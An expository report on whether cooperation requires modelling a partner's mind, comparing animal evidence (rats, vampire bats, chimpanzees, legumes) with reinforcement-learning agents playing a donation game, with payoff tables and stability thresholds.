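# How much modelling of other minds cooperation requires, in animals and in artificial agents

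## What counts as cooperation and what counts as modelling a partner

Cooperation is behaviour that benefits a partner and leaves both sides better off, on average, than if neither had cooperated. For example, bacteria secrete molecules that scavenge iron for the cells around them. Legumes house and feed microbes that supply them with nitrogen, vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have missed a meal, and people trade with strangers.

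Few of these organisms are likely to represent what a partner thinks, and some have no nervous system at all. Yet researchers who study humans often treat mind-reading as key to cooperation. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, a review of work across species, lists five processes that may underlie the unusual extent of human cooperation, including mentalizing (working out what others think and want) and shared intentionality (pursuing a goal jointly). Some designers of artificial agents have reasoned similarly and built in a component that infers a partner's goals or beliefs. A soybean plant can keep up a partnership without any of this, which raises the question of what modelling a partner adds.

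Three questions about cooperation and modelling need separate answers. The first is whether cooperation requires a model of the partner. One clear case of cooperation without such a model is enough to show that it does not. The second is whether a model is sufficient for cooperation. An agent could predict its partner perfectly and use the prediction to cheat, so an agent may be good at modelling but unwilling to cooperate. The third is whether modelling widens the conditions under which cooperation holds, so that it survives longer delays, unfamiliar partners or cheating that is hard to spot. A single example proves little here, and the useful evidence comes from comparing agents that face the same payoffs but differ in what they know about a partner.

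### Cooperation and social dilemmas

Biologists often define cooperation more narrowly than the opening sentence does. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, count a trait as cooperative only if it benefits another individual and natural selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. Elephant dung, their example, fails this test because elephants did not evolve to produce it for the dung beetles that depend on it. By the same reasoning, two strains of bacteria that live on each other's waste are not cooperating. Artificial agents have no such evolutionary history, so a definition that covers both them and animals has to rest on payoffs. Under that definition the two strains do cooperate, since each does better when the other is present. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* warns that sorting such dependencies into cooperators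 and cheats makes them harder to explain, and this report relies little on them.

The payoff definition also excludes some helping that biologists would include. A sterile worker ant that brings food to its sisters benefits only through the genes it shares with them. Kin selection, in which a gene spreads because its bearers help relatives that also carry it, explains such cases. According to West and Griffin, it is probably also the most common reason bacteria cooperate, since clonal growth surrounds a cell with copies of itself. Iron-scavenging bacteria do meet the payoff definition, though, because a cell takes up what its neighbours release.

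In some cooperation, no party gains by holding back. *The Interplay of Cognition and Cooperation* (Brosnan, Salwiczek and Bshary, 2010) cites observations of golden jackals in which pairs had six times the hunting success of single animals, so a jackal that hangs back reduces its own chance of eating. The harder cases are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by not cooperating though all do better if all cooperate. West and Griffin describe a laboratory test for a social dilemma, using two bacterial strains that are identical except that only one secretes a useful substance. The secreting strain should do better when the strains are grown apart, but the other should win when they are grown together, because it shares the benefit of the substance without using resources to make it. Experiments on several species have confirmed this. Something similar happens in the lungs of people with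 cystic fibrosis, where the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* gradually loses its shared iron-scavenging molecules during a long infection, apparently because cells that only take up the molecules outcompete the cells that make them.

### The give-or-keep game

A small game captures the same conflict in numbers. Each of two players may pay 1 to give its partner 3, or may keep and do nothing. When both choose at once, the payoffs are these, with the player's own payoff first and the partner's second:

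| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player gives** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player keeps** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Keeping leaves the player better off by 1 whatever the partner does. The player gets 3 instead of 2 if the partner gives, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner keeps. But if both give, they get 2 each, instead of the nothing they get if both keep.

Game theorists call the general form the donation game. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, write the cost of a gift as *c* and its benefit as *b*, with *b* greater than *c*. If both players give, each gets *b* − *c*, and if both keep, each gets 0. If only one gives, the giver gets −*c* and the other gets *b*. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to keep, since an equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing theirs alone. Playing a fixed and known number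 of rounds doesn't change this outcome. Neither player has a reason to give in the last round, so neither has a reason to give in the round before it, and so on back to the first. If there is always some chance of another round, however, information about the partner becomes useful, because a player can make its giving depend on what the partner has done.

### Six levels of partner modelling

From here on, a partner model means any information inside an agent about a particular partner that changes how the agent acts towards it. This definition is deliberately broad, so even a trace of one refusal qualifies. Psychologists and philosophers have mostly been interested in theory of mind, a richer capacity to attribute mental states such as seeing, knowing, wanting or believing to others. The scale below covers both, but it was devised for this report and is not an established classification.

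| Level | What the agent has about its partner | A rule this would allow in the give-or-keep game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Always give, or always keep |
| 1 | Its presence or last act | Give if the partner gave last time |
| 2 | A record of its conduct | Give if the partner has given in most rounds |
| 3 | A prediction of its behaviour | Give if a gift now makes a return gift likely |
| 4 | What it sees, knows or wants | Give if the partner can see where the gift comes from |
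| 5 | What it believes about oneself | Give if the partner would otherwise take one for a cheat |

Social spiders of the genus *Stegodyphus* show how much level 0 can achieve. Brosnan and colleagues describe how each spider responds on its own to the vibrations of prey caught in the web, then pulls the prey towards home. Because the spiders share a nest, they all pull the same way, and together they haul in prey too large for any one of them, even if no spider notices the others.

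Norway rats illustrate level 1. They give more food to a partner that has fed them than to one that has not, and Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, conclude from a series of experiments that the rats go by the most recent encounter instead of adding up a history. Common vampire bats, as Schweinfurth and Call interpret them, belong at level 2. A bat gives blood to companions with which it has a bond, and the bond grows out of help received over a long time. The bond therefore works as a record of that help even if the bat remembers no single meal. A program would be at level 3 if it calculated from past rounds that its partner answers nine gifts in ten with a gift, and gave because of this forecast.

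The examples for the top two levels come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), and both are disputed. A subordinate chimpanzee competing with a dominant one prefers food that a barrier hides from its rival, as if it knew what the rival could see (level 4). A piping plover leads a predator away from its nest by dragging a wing as though it were broken, and adjusts the display to the predator's position. Carolyn Ristau, who studied these birds in the field, left open whether the plover wants the predator to believe the bird is injured, which would be level 5. Neither case involves cooperation, and an animal may be able to model other minds but use the ability mainly against them.

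The levels describe behaviours, not species. A person who holds a door for whoever is behind them is acting at level 1, even if they can also act at higher levels.

### Why behaviour seldom fixes the level

Knowing why a trait exists reveals little about how it works. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, separate ultimate explanations, which concern why a behaviour exists, from proximate ones, which concern the mechanism that produces it. Most models of the evolution of cooperation offer ultimate explanations. They can show that individuals benefit from giving to those who give, and that selection will therefore favour creatures that behave as if they had worked this out. Other evidence is needed to establish whether any creature does work it out.

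Even a complete record of play may not show what strategy a player is following. Rossetti and Hilbe point out that if two players of the give-or-keep game give in every round, their play fits equally well with giving to anyone, copying the partner's last move, or giving until the partner refuses once and then stopping for ever. Players using these strategies would behave differently only after somebody keeps, perhaps by mistake. Similarly, animals may act together without understanding cooperation. In *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition*, Jelbert, Singh and colleagues (2015) found that crows could produce collaborative behaviour by carrying over earlier experience, without understanding how cooperation brought about the result.

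False alarm calls can be explained with or without modelling other minds. Some birds and monkeys give an alarm call when there is no predator, and the others scatter. The caller looks as if it is trying to give them a false belief, which would be level 5. Brosnan and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. An animal under attack from a dominant may once have called out from stress, and when the dominant fled, the caller learned that calling ends attacks. This explanation doesn't require the caller to represent anything about its audience, so it places the behaviour at level 0.

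The longest-running dispute of this sort, over the border between levels 3 and 4, is about whether animals read minds or only behaviour. In the chimpanzee experiment that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, the subordinate could have attributed sight to its rival, or it could have tracked the line from the rival's head to the food and learned that food at the end of an unbroken line tends to disappear. Sceptics such as Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli call the second ability behaviour-reading. Their objection, known as the logical problem, is that an animal can only learn what another sees from some observable cue, so an experiment that varies what the rival sees also varies the cue.

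Defenders of mind-reading reply that the behaviour-reading account gets more complicated as experiments accumulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that, by one count, it needed at least nine separate rules to cover the chimpanzee results available in 2007, whereas the single assumption that chimpanzees attribute seeing to others would cover them all. Sceptics consider nine basic rules simpler than one sophisticated concept, and the two sides have no agreed measure of simplicity. Defenders also complain of a double standard, since humans too must infer others' mental states from behaviour.

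Cecilia Heyes, herself a sceptic, proposed a test in 1998. An animal first learns, by wearing them, that goggles with one colour of frame are transparent and goggles with another are opaque. It then watches a rival put on a pair. The animal would have to use its own experience of the goggles to judge whether the rival can see, since the frame's colour doesn't show where the rival is looking. Experimenters have since run variants with chimpanzees and ravens and reported positive results, which some sceptics still reject. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill take a middle position. They suggest that some animals keep track of which objects another individual has had in view, and where, without any concept of belief. Such an animal could pass some tests of false belief (whether it expects another to act on outdated information) but could not represent how a thing appears to someone else.

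A form of cooperation does not require theory of mind if an agent that only reads behaviour could do the same thing, so this can be shown without settling the dispute. Finding out whether a given animal uses theory of mind or only reads behaviour requires experiments in which the two methods lead to different acts, and those are rare.

### How much cognition cooperation needs

Biologists and psychologists also disagree about the abilities lower on the scale. Brosnan and colleagues hold that cooperation needs no advanced cognition, and that cooperation alone does not show that an organism has a complex mind. Their main example is the legume, whose roots grow nodules that shelter nitrogen-fixing bacteria and supply them with carbohydrates. Some bacterial lines save energy by fixing less nitrogen than others. Experiments have shown that the plant grows more new roots where it receives more nitrogen,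 which limits cheating. In their account, the plant can do this without a brain because its genes determine its first investment, so it has no decision to make. It responds to the present flow of nitrogen, so it needs no memory. The bacteria stay put, so the plant can respond to them by location without recognising them. Growing roots where nitrogen is plentiful also benefits the plant immediately, so it need not wait for the cheating bacteria to change their behaviour.

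Cooperation demands more of an animal without these conveniences. If partners move about, the animal must usually recognise them, though this doesn't require a large brain, since paper wasps, burying beetles and lobsters can recognise individuals. If favours are separated in time, the animal needs some kind of memory and must accept a loss now for a benefit later.

Stevens and Hauser (2004), in *Why be nice?*, start from those demands. They agree that cooperation with immediate benefits is common in animals. Their claim is about reciprocity, the alternation of costly favours, which they expect to be rare because most animals lack the patience, number sense and memory to sustain it. Patience is the best quantified of these. In the model they use, a reward of size *A* that arrives after a delay *D* has a present value of

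*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *k* measures how steeply the animal discounts the future. Estimates of *k* are 0.67 per second for pigeons, 0.17 per second for rats and 0.014 per month for humans. In the give-or-keep game, a player that pays 1 now in the hope of receiving 3 later should do so only while the delayed 3 is worth more than 1, that is, while *kD* is less than 2. A pigeon would therefore refuse to wait longer than about 3 seconds, a rat about 12 seconds and a person about 12 years. The comparison is rough, since the human estimate comes from money and the others from food, but the gap is enormous.

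Experiments with blue jays are consistent with this. Pairs of birds hopped onto perches to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which includes the give-or-keep game as a special case. They cooperated consistently only when the partner copied their last move and food also piled up in clear tubes over several rounds instead of arriving after each one. Letting food pile up made the immediate reward less tempting. Cotton-top tamarins could pull a tool to feed a partner at no gain to themselves, and did so more for partners that always pulled than for partners that never did. Still, they pulled less than half the time, and they gave less as each game went on.

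Rats are a difficult case for the argument from patience. In the experiments that Schweinfurth and Call review, rats returned food to a helpful partner after delays of up to six days. An animal that weighed future meals at the rate just given would never give up food for a benefit so far off. More likely, rats do not weigh future meals at all. Schweinfurth and Call suggest that a rat forms a good or bad attitude to its partner during an encounter and acts on it at the next opportunity. They add that people seldom calculate either when they return a favour, so a definition of reciprocity that required calculation would exclude most human reciprocity.

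Much of the disagreement is about what reciprocity involves, and the two camps have moved closer. Stevens and Duque (2016), in *The psychology of reciprocal altruism*, hold that different forms of reciprocity need different psychological building blocks. Brosnan and colleagues grant that simple associative learning probably hinders stable cooperation, because an animal gives something up at once and benefits too late to connect the benefit with what it did. Neither side has much direct evidence. *What matters for cooperation?*, a paper from 2020, notes that experimenters have done little to test the proposed prerequisites. Even Stevens and Hauser's list of essential ingredients, which includes counting, timing, self-control and the recall of reputations, leaves out the attribution of beliefs, so their pessimism about animals concerns levels 1 and 2.

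### Artificial agents as a comparison

Artificial agents allow a different kind of test, because experimenters choose what goes into them. Many of the agents in later sections use reinforcement learning. Such an agent observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts how it chooses so that it takes better-rewarded actions more often. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time, each from its own rewards. The simplest kind, an independent learner, treats the other agents like any other part of its environment.

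In the give-or-keep game, if the partner gives with probability *p*, giving earns 3*p* − 1 on average and keeping earns 3*p*. Keeping always earns 1 more on average, whatever *p* is, so two independent learners that don't observe earlier rounds will drift towards keeping and end with nothing. Neither can learn that its own conduct affects *p*. If each learner also observes the partner's last move, the same algorithm may learn that gifts tend to follow gifts. It then works at level 1, although it is still an independent learner in the technical sense.

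The closest equivalent in animals to a learning algorithm is operant conditioning, in which an animal repeats behaviour that had good results and drops behaviour that had bad ones. Brosnan and colleagues stress that the outcome must follow the behaviour quickly, within less than a second to some minutes depending on the species, except in special cases such as learning to avoid a food that caused illness. A learning algorithm can connect an act with a reward many steps later, and it can play millions of rounds, far more than a bat could experience in its lifetime.

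When an artificial agent with a known design cooperates, that design is sufficient for cooperation under those conditions, so nothing more is required there. An animal in a similar situation may still work differently. An agent's failure to cooperate doesn't prove much either, since a different training regime might have succeeded. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions simple neural networks that pass some of the more demanding non-verbal tests of false belief, although they lack much of the mental equipment that humans and other animals presumably share. Their success weakens the inference that anything passing such a test has a concept of belief, but how apes pass is still an open question.

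## Reciprocity with little or no memory of the partner

### Cooperation that pays at once

An animal needs no information about its partner if cooperating is already its best option. Suppose that in the give-or-keep game a gift brought the giver 2 as well as bringing the partner 3. After subtracting the 1 it gives up, the giver would be 1 better off than if it had kept, whatever the partner did, so two players at level 0 would both give. Jackals that hunt in pairs and spiders that share a web play something like this altered game.

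Birds that mob predators may play it too. According to *Game theory in biology*, a review of fifty years of research, parents with a nest nearby often start the mob. Birds that join later run less risk and gain more from a large mob that drives the predator away. Many joiners belong to other species, and keeping track of favours across species would take surprising sophistication. Field experiments with pied flycatchers support reciprocity between neighbours, but the immediate benefit might also explain their mobbing.

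Sometimes cooperating partners each give something up, but the return comes so fast that neither needs to remember anything. Schweinfurth and Call describe this as hard-wired reciprocity. For example, plants and the fungi on their roots exchange nutrients, and each side's donation automatically follows the other's. This mechanism suits fixed, immediate exchanges, so it can't explain how an animal returns a favour the next day.

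### Rules that store one round of play

Under the original rules of the give-or-keep game, a player that remembers only one round can sustain cooperation. Game theorists have closely studied two rules that need no more memory than this. A player using tit-for-tat gives in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move if the payoff was high (2 or 3) and changes it if the payoff was low (0 or −1). It therefore gives after any round in which both players made the same move, and keeps after any round in which their moves differed. Both rules are at level 1, but win-stay, lose-shift requires only the player's own last move and payoff, so an animal could follow it without noticing that it had a partner.

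Whether it pays to give to a tit-for-tat player depends on the chance of playing again. Call this chance *w*, so that the game reaches a second round with probability *w*, a third with probability *w*², and so on. A player that always gives earns 2 in every round, and its expected total is

2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2 / (1 − *w*).

A player that always keeps earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because tit-for-tat then keeps as well. A player that always gives expects 2 / (1 − *w*), which is at least 3 when *w* ≥ 1/3. A player that alternates, starting with keeping, expects (3 − *w*) / (1 − *w*²), which exceeds the reward for always giving only if *w* is below 1/3. For a gift with cost *c* and benefit *b*, the threshold is *c*/*b*.

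A threshold of 1/3 is easy to meet, since games need to last only one and a half rounds on average. Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A lone tit-for-tat player among players that always keep loses 1 to each new partner and then keeps like everyone else. Universal keeping is therefore also stable, and a population that starts there cannot easily shift to cooperation.

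### What one mistake does

Tit-for-tat performs poorly when players make mistakes. In the table below, player A keeps by mistake in round 2, and both players follow their rule in all the other rounds. A's payoff is listed first.

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Payoffs | Two win-stay, lose-shift players | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both give | 2, 2 | Both give | 2, 2 |
| 2 | A keeps by mistake, B gives | 3, −1 | A keeps by mistake, B gives | 3, −1 |
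| 3 | A gives, B keeps | −1, 3 | Both keep | 0, 0 |
| 4 | A keeps, B gives | 3, −1 | Both give | 2, 2 |
| 5 | A gives, B keeps | −1, 3 | Both give | 2, 2 |

The tit-for-tat players go on punishing each other in turn, and each averages 1 per round instead of 2. A second mistake is equally likely to restore mutual giving, if the player due to keep gives instead, or to leave both keeping until another mistake, if the player due to give keeps. Over a very long game in which mistaken gifts and mistaken refusals are equally common, both players give in a quarter of rounds, only one gives in half, and both keep in the remaining quarter. Each player's average payoff is therefore 1 per round, however rare the mistakes are.

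Win-stay, lose-shift recovers in two rounds, but it needs a longer expected interaction to deter cheating. A player that keeps once against it gains 1 immediately (3 instead of 2) and loses 2 in the next round (0 instead of 2). The loss outweighs the gain only if 2*w* is greater than 1, so *w* must be above 1/2. The strategy is also easy to exploit. Against a partner that never gives, it gives in every other round, because the low payoff from mutual keeping makes it switch back to giving.

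Another remedy is to forgive some refusals at random, as generous tit-for-tat does. This benefits cheats as well as partners who refused by mistake. An agent that can infer a partner's motives may be able to tell the two apart.

### Rats that help strangers and rats that remember helpers

Female Norway rats give more help after receiving it, even when the new partner is not one that helped them. Rutte and Taborsky (2007), in *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, separated two rats with a wire mesh. One could pull a stick to move a tray and deliver an oat flake to the other, but got nothing itself. On five successive days, each of 19 females met strangers, drawn from a set of three, that pulled for her. On the sixth day, she could pull for a different stranger. Every female also went through a comparison treatment in which the strangers did not pull and the experimenter gave her the same number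 of flakes, eight, at the end of the session.

After being helped, the rats pulled a median of 0.86 times a minute, against 0.71 after meeting unhelpful strangers, an average increase of 21 per cent. Alone in the cage they pulled only 0.29 times a minute, so the presence of a recipient mattered. The rats knew nothing about how the new partner had behaved, which puts this behaviour at level 0. They drew instead on their experience with the rats they had recently met. Biologists call the rule "help anyone if someone helped you" generalised reciprocity.

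Generalised reciprocity can be beneficial if helpfulness varies between groups, because recent experience then predicts how the next partner will behave. However, it protects poorly against cheats. A rat that refuses to help makes its victim less likely to help the next rat the victim meets, and the cheat suffers only if the refusals eventually reach it. In models, generalised reciprocity can therefore evolve in small groups, where this is more likely to happen.

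In a follow-up, Rutte and Taborsky found rats 50.7 per cent more likely to help a partner that had helped them than to help an unknown rat after anonymous help. In another experiment that Schweinfurth and Call describe, rats did not give food in return when food had arrived in a partner's presence but the partner had not provided it, so a good mood after a meal can't fully explain why rats help.

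Rats can evidently keep separate impressions of several partners, each based on one seven-minute meeting. Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021), in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, introduced each of 24 female rats to four partners on four consecutive days. In one treatment only the fourth partner refused to help, and in the other only the fourth helped. On the fifth day the rat could pull to feed one of the four. Twenty-one of the 24 gave more to a past helper than to a past refuser, and the median delay before the first pull was 7 seconds for helpers and 107 seconds for refusers. Neither the rat's most recent encounter with a different partner nor the number of days since it had met the partner being tested made a detectable difference.

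The rats also gave more to partners that had given more (a correlation of 0.49), although Schweinfurth and Call had concluded two years earlier that rats do not match the amounts they receive. The rats need not have counted, since a more generous partner could leave a better impression.

Training makes all of these results harder to interpret. Before the 2007 experiment, each rat had spent eight weeks exchanging food with a littermate, in 35 sessions as donor and 35 as receiver, with gaps that lengthened to two days. This may have taught the rats that helping is rewarded, so the experiments are better evidence of what rats can do than of what they usually do. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, a review, acknowledges this criticism and responds by citing studies in which rats groomed each other reciprocally without any training.

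### Vampire bats

Vampire bats give up more when they share food, and they do so without training. A common vampire bat dies after two to three days without blood. Early fieldwork in Costa Rica did not settle whether the bats were doing more than helping relatives. Of the 110 donations observed, 70 per cent were from mothers to their pups. The observers knew how the two bats were related in 21 of the other donations, and only one of those was between unrelated bats.

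To separate kinship from reciprocity, Carter and Wilkinson (2013, *Food sharing in vampire bats*) studied captive bats that had lived together but differed in relatedness. Over two years they fasted 20 bats one at a time and recorded which others fed them. Of the pairs that shared food, 64 per cent were unrelated, close to the 67 per cent expected if bats ignored kinship. The best predictor of how much one bat gave another was how much it received from that bat over the whole study, and kinship had no detectable effect of its own.

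However, the bats were not playing tit-for-tat. A companion review, *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013), reports that a donation was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the most recent donation in the other direction, and only after controlling for the total food the hungry bat received. In each trial, about four bats fed the hungry one, and they were usually the same ones. Donations balanced out over months, which fits a slowly built bond and keeps the bats at level 2.

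A vampire bat takes a risk when it first feeds a stranger, even if bonds work well later. In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) brought together 27 adult females from two distant sites in Panama, followed them and some captive-born young for 15 months, and ran 638 fasting trials. New food-sharing relationships formed in only about a tenth of the possible pairs. In those pairs, the future recipient groomed the future donor more and more often before the first meal, and the increase stopped once sharing began. Thirteen pairs of former strangers came to feed each other, compared with 4.6 expected by chance.

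These findings support a strategy that biologists call raising the stakes. In the give-or-keep game, a player using it would first give up 0.1 to bring the partner 0.3, and move to full gifts only if the partner returns the small ones. A player that meets a cheat then loses 0.1 instead of 1. Grooming takes less from the giver than sharing blood, so it may serve as the small gift.

The evidence that bats enforce reciprocity is incomplete. In *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson (2015) found that a hungry female received less food when they kept a past donor away from her than when they kept a control bat away. Other bats did not fully make up the loss, so her donors were not interchangeable. But reciprocity also implies that bats withhold food from partners that stop returning it. Carter and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that proving this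 would take an experiment that stops one member of a pair from reciprocating and measures whether the other then gives less.

### Does reciprocity need counting and patience?

Stevens and Hauser's doubts about animal reciprocity concern counting, memory and patience. If a player values the next round's payoff at a fraction *d* of the present one, the condition for giving to a tit-for-tat player becomes *wd* ≥ 1/3. An impatient animal with a very small *d* should therefore keep even if it is certain to meet its partner again. The blue jays that Stephens and colleagues tested fit this well, since letting the food pile up delayed the reward for keeping as well as the reward for giving.

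Schweinfurth and Call reply that the objection applies only to calculated reciprocity, in which an animal adds up the help it has given and received. The rats rely on their latest impression (attitudinal reciprocity) and the bats rely on a bond (emotion-based reciprocity), neither of which involves a tally.

Research on memory mostly supports the view that reciprocity need not depend on exact records of past favours. Many species seem able to represent only about four items or events exactly, which would restrict calculated reciprocity to very short histories. Memory for simple associations is far less limited, and pigeons have learned 800 to 1,200 of them and baboons at least 3,500. In one experiment, people keeping track of ten partners made errors more than 20 per cent of the time. Some models suggest that reciprocity is unlikely to evolve in groups of four if players err just 2 per cent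 of the time. Since people do return favours in much larger groups, they probably rely on something other than exact records. Among other animals, Schweinfurth and Call find convincing evidence of calculated reciprocity in only one pair of orang-utans.

A species may also use more than one mechanism. Brown capuchin monkeys returned recent favours when tested in pairs, but when tested in threes, the same monkeys favoured the partner they were bonded with. Similarly, people often keep score with strangers and business partners but rarely with friends.

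The reply deals with counting and memory, and partly with patience. Natural selection favours a habit of reciprocating if the returns come often enough over a lifetime, which depends on *w* and the payoffs. Impatience matters only if an individual compares the meal in front of it with a later one, as the jays perhaps did. According to *Game theory in biology*, it remains unsettled how common reciprocity is in nature, and researchers increasingly look for other explanations for cooperation. These include coercion and cases where helping benefits the helper as a by-product of the recipient's own selfish behaviour.

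### Why independent learners settle on keeping

Independent learners that observe the last round usually end up keeping rather than giving, even though they have all the memory that tit-for-tat requires and no trouble counting. At first both play more or less at random, so a learner's partner is no more likely to give after a gift than after a refusal. Giving therefore lowers a learner's payoff by 1 and brings nothing in return, and each learner comes to value keeping more. Once both keep, an occasional exploratory gift meets another refusal, which reinforces keeping. They could escape if both began to reward gifts at about the same time, but neither gains by starting first. An independent learner also can't take into account that its gifts might change what its partner learns, though some agents that infer their co-player within an episode can.

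Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that mutual keeping is stable in the repeated game no matter how much the agents value the future, as long as they rarely explore.

They also found that learners can appear to cooperate in the single-round game. If both start with high expectations and seldom explore, they may give most of the time. When keeping briefly looks better, both switch to it, and its estimated value collapses because neither is now receiving gifts. The estimate for giving has hardly changed, so they go back to giving, although keeping would still earn each of them more. The effect disappears once they explore enough, which in the give-or-keep game means choosing at random in more than about 42 per cent of rounds. Apparent cooperation between simple learners in a simulation may therefore be a result of too little exploration.

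### Learners that value the future

Geng and colleagues then asked when self-interested learners can sustain cooperation properly. Their main learning rule is Q-learning. An agent stores a value *Q*(*o*, *a*) for each action *a* it could take after each observation *o*, which here is what both players did in the previous round. The value estimates all the reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the higher value, and otherwise it acts at random. After receiving a reward *r* and making a new observation *o*′, it adjusts its estimate:

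*Q*(*o*, *a*) ← *Q*(*o*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*o*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*o*, *a*)].

The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before. The learning rate *α* determines how far the estimate moves, and the agents average the correction over a batch of rounds. The discount factor *γ* weights the next round's rewards, as *w* did in the earlier calculation.

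With rare exploration, win-stay, lose-shift is stable if *γ* is greater than *c*/(*b* − *c*). In the give-or-keep game this threshold is 1/2, the same as for *w* above. Random moves act as mistakes and raise the threshold, to about 0.65 for agents that choose at random a tenth of the time. A harsher rule called grim trigger, which gives only after a round in which both gave, needs a *γ* above 1/3. It fails among very far-sighted learners that seldom explore, because once cooperation has stopped, it becomes worth giving in the hope that the partner gives at random in the same round and cooperation resumes.

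Tit-for-tat is not stable for these learners. A tit-for-tat partner responds only to the learner's latest move, so the advantage of giving over keeping is the same whatever happened in the previous round. If *γ* is above 1/3, the learner learns to always give, even after a refusal. It therefore stops retaliating, which removes the threat that sustained its partner's cooperation.

In the simulations, agents began with estimates that favoured keeping in every situation, but they learned win-stay, lose-shift. Chance made this possible, because each update used a batch of only 64 rounds and estimates from small samples fluctuate. When a run of luck made giving look better to both agents, they could reach a region where giving really was better, and the payoffs then kept them there. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the batch size. The researchers tested the effect of chance directly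 in a different game, in which joint cooperation and joint defection are both stable, and agents escaped defection faster with smaller batches.

The agents in these simulations valued the next round's payoff almost as much as the current one (*γ* = 0.999), and a gift gave the recipient five times what the giver gave up. With those payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift would be stable for any *γ* above 1/4. The proofs establish when cooperation lasts once learned, and the simulations show that agents can learn it when *γ* is far above that threshold. Besides the learning rule, the design gives each agent a memory of the last round and a partner that stays the same, but no concern for the partner's payoff.

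In one of their variants, the agents don't remember the partner at all. They see only whether their surroundings are rich or degraded, and a gift is worth more in rich surroundings. The surroundings become or stay rich if both agents give, and are degraded if either refuses. If a gift brings 3 in rich surroundings and 1.5 in degraded ones, an agent that keeps its gift saves 1 now and loses 1.5 in the next round, so unconditional giving is stable if *γ* is above 2/3. The agents face a social dilemma in each round, but they can sustain cooperation at level 0 because the surroundings carry the effects of their actions into the next round.

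### Learners that care how others fare

Another approach changes the agents' goals by adding a social preference, a term that depends on the partner's payoff. Suppose a player in the give-or-keep game adds a fraction *α* of its partner's payoff to its own. A gift then changes its total by 3*α* − 1, so it gives whenever *α* is above 1/3, even in a single round with a stranger. Most earlier designs let agents read each other's rewards directly, which is seldom possible outside a simulation.

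Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed that access. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies the same predictor to the other agents' observations and actions, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place. The social preference uses these estimates during training. After training, the agent acts on its own observations without using the estimates.

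The researchers used three games with larger groups. In Escape Room, at least half the agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before the rest can leave and gain 10 points each. Ordinary independent learners never learned to pull it, while the best agents with estimated rewards reached the optimum, as did agents that saw the true rewards. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river for no reward. Independent learners rarely cleaned, and all the versions with estimated rewards produced about as many apples as their counterparts with true rewards. In Commons Harvest, where agents must leave apples uneaten so that more can grow, the estimates were less accurate. The best agents with estimated rewards harvested twice as much as ordinary learners but less than agents with true rewards.

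Groups with high output sometimes divided the work unequally. The most productive group in Clean Up had access to true rewards and collected 1,530 apples, but its two poorest members did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest ate nothing. Agents that used estimated rewards and disliked inequality collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, and each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate a fifth of the apples.

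Estimating how another agent fares comes close to level 4, though these agents assume that others share their tastes instead of learning what others value. In one test, two of five agents valued apples twice as highly as the others did, which made the estimates wrong. Groups using estimated rewards still divided the returns more evenly than groups using true rewards, with a similar total, so accurate knowledge of what a partner wants was evidently unnecessary here.

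Mohamed and colleagues had to supply much besides learning. They wrote concern for others into each agent's objective and tuned the strength of that concern for each game. They also gave every agent the others' observations and actions during training. All members of a group had the same kind of preference, so no agent met a purely selfish partner. In the give-or-keep game, an agent with a fixed *α* above 1/3 would go on giving to such a partner and lose 1 every round.

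## Choosing partners and leaving cheats

Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift are rules for two players who cannot change partners. Many animals can leave a partner that treats them badly, and the risk of losing a partner can outweigh the benefit of cheating even if neither side predicts what the other will do.

### What a cheat loses when its partner leaves

Suppose two players of the give-or-keep game have both been giving. A player that keeps once gains 1. If its partner then leaves, the cheat earns nothing until it finds a new partner, which loses it 2 per round, so even one round alone outweighs the gain.

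How long the cheat stays alone depends on how easily it can find a replacement. As before, let *w* be the chance that a player gets another round. Let *f* be the chance, in each round, that a player without a partner finds a new one that gives. The chance that the cheat is still in the game but alone is *w*(1 − *f*) in the next round, the square of this in the round after, and so on. Adding up the series gives the expected number of rounds alone, *w*(1 − *f*) / [1 − *w*(1 − *f*)]. Cheating once brings no profit if twice this number is at least 1, which requires

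*w*(1 − *f*) ≥ 1/3.

If no replacement ever turns up, *f* is 0 and the condition is the same as for tit-for-tat. The table shows what happens when *w* is 0.9.

| Chance per round of finding a new partner that gives | Expected rounds alone | Expected loss | Gain from cheating once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 18 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, a cheat can earn 3 from a new partner every round, while two partners who stay together and keep giving earn 2 each, so the threat of leaving does not deter cheating.

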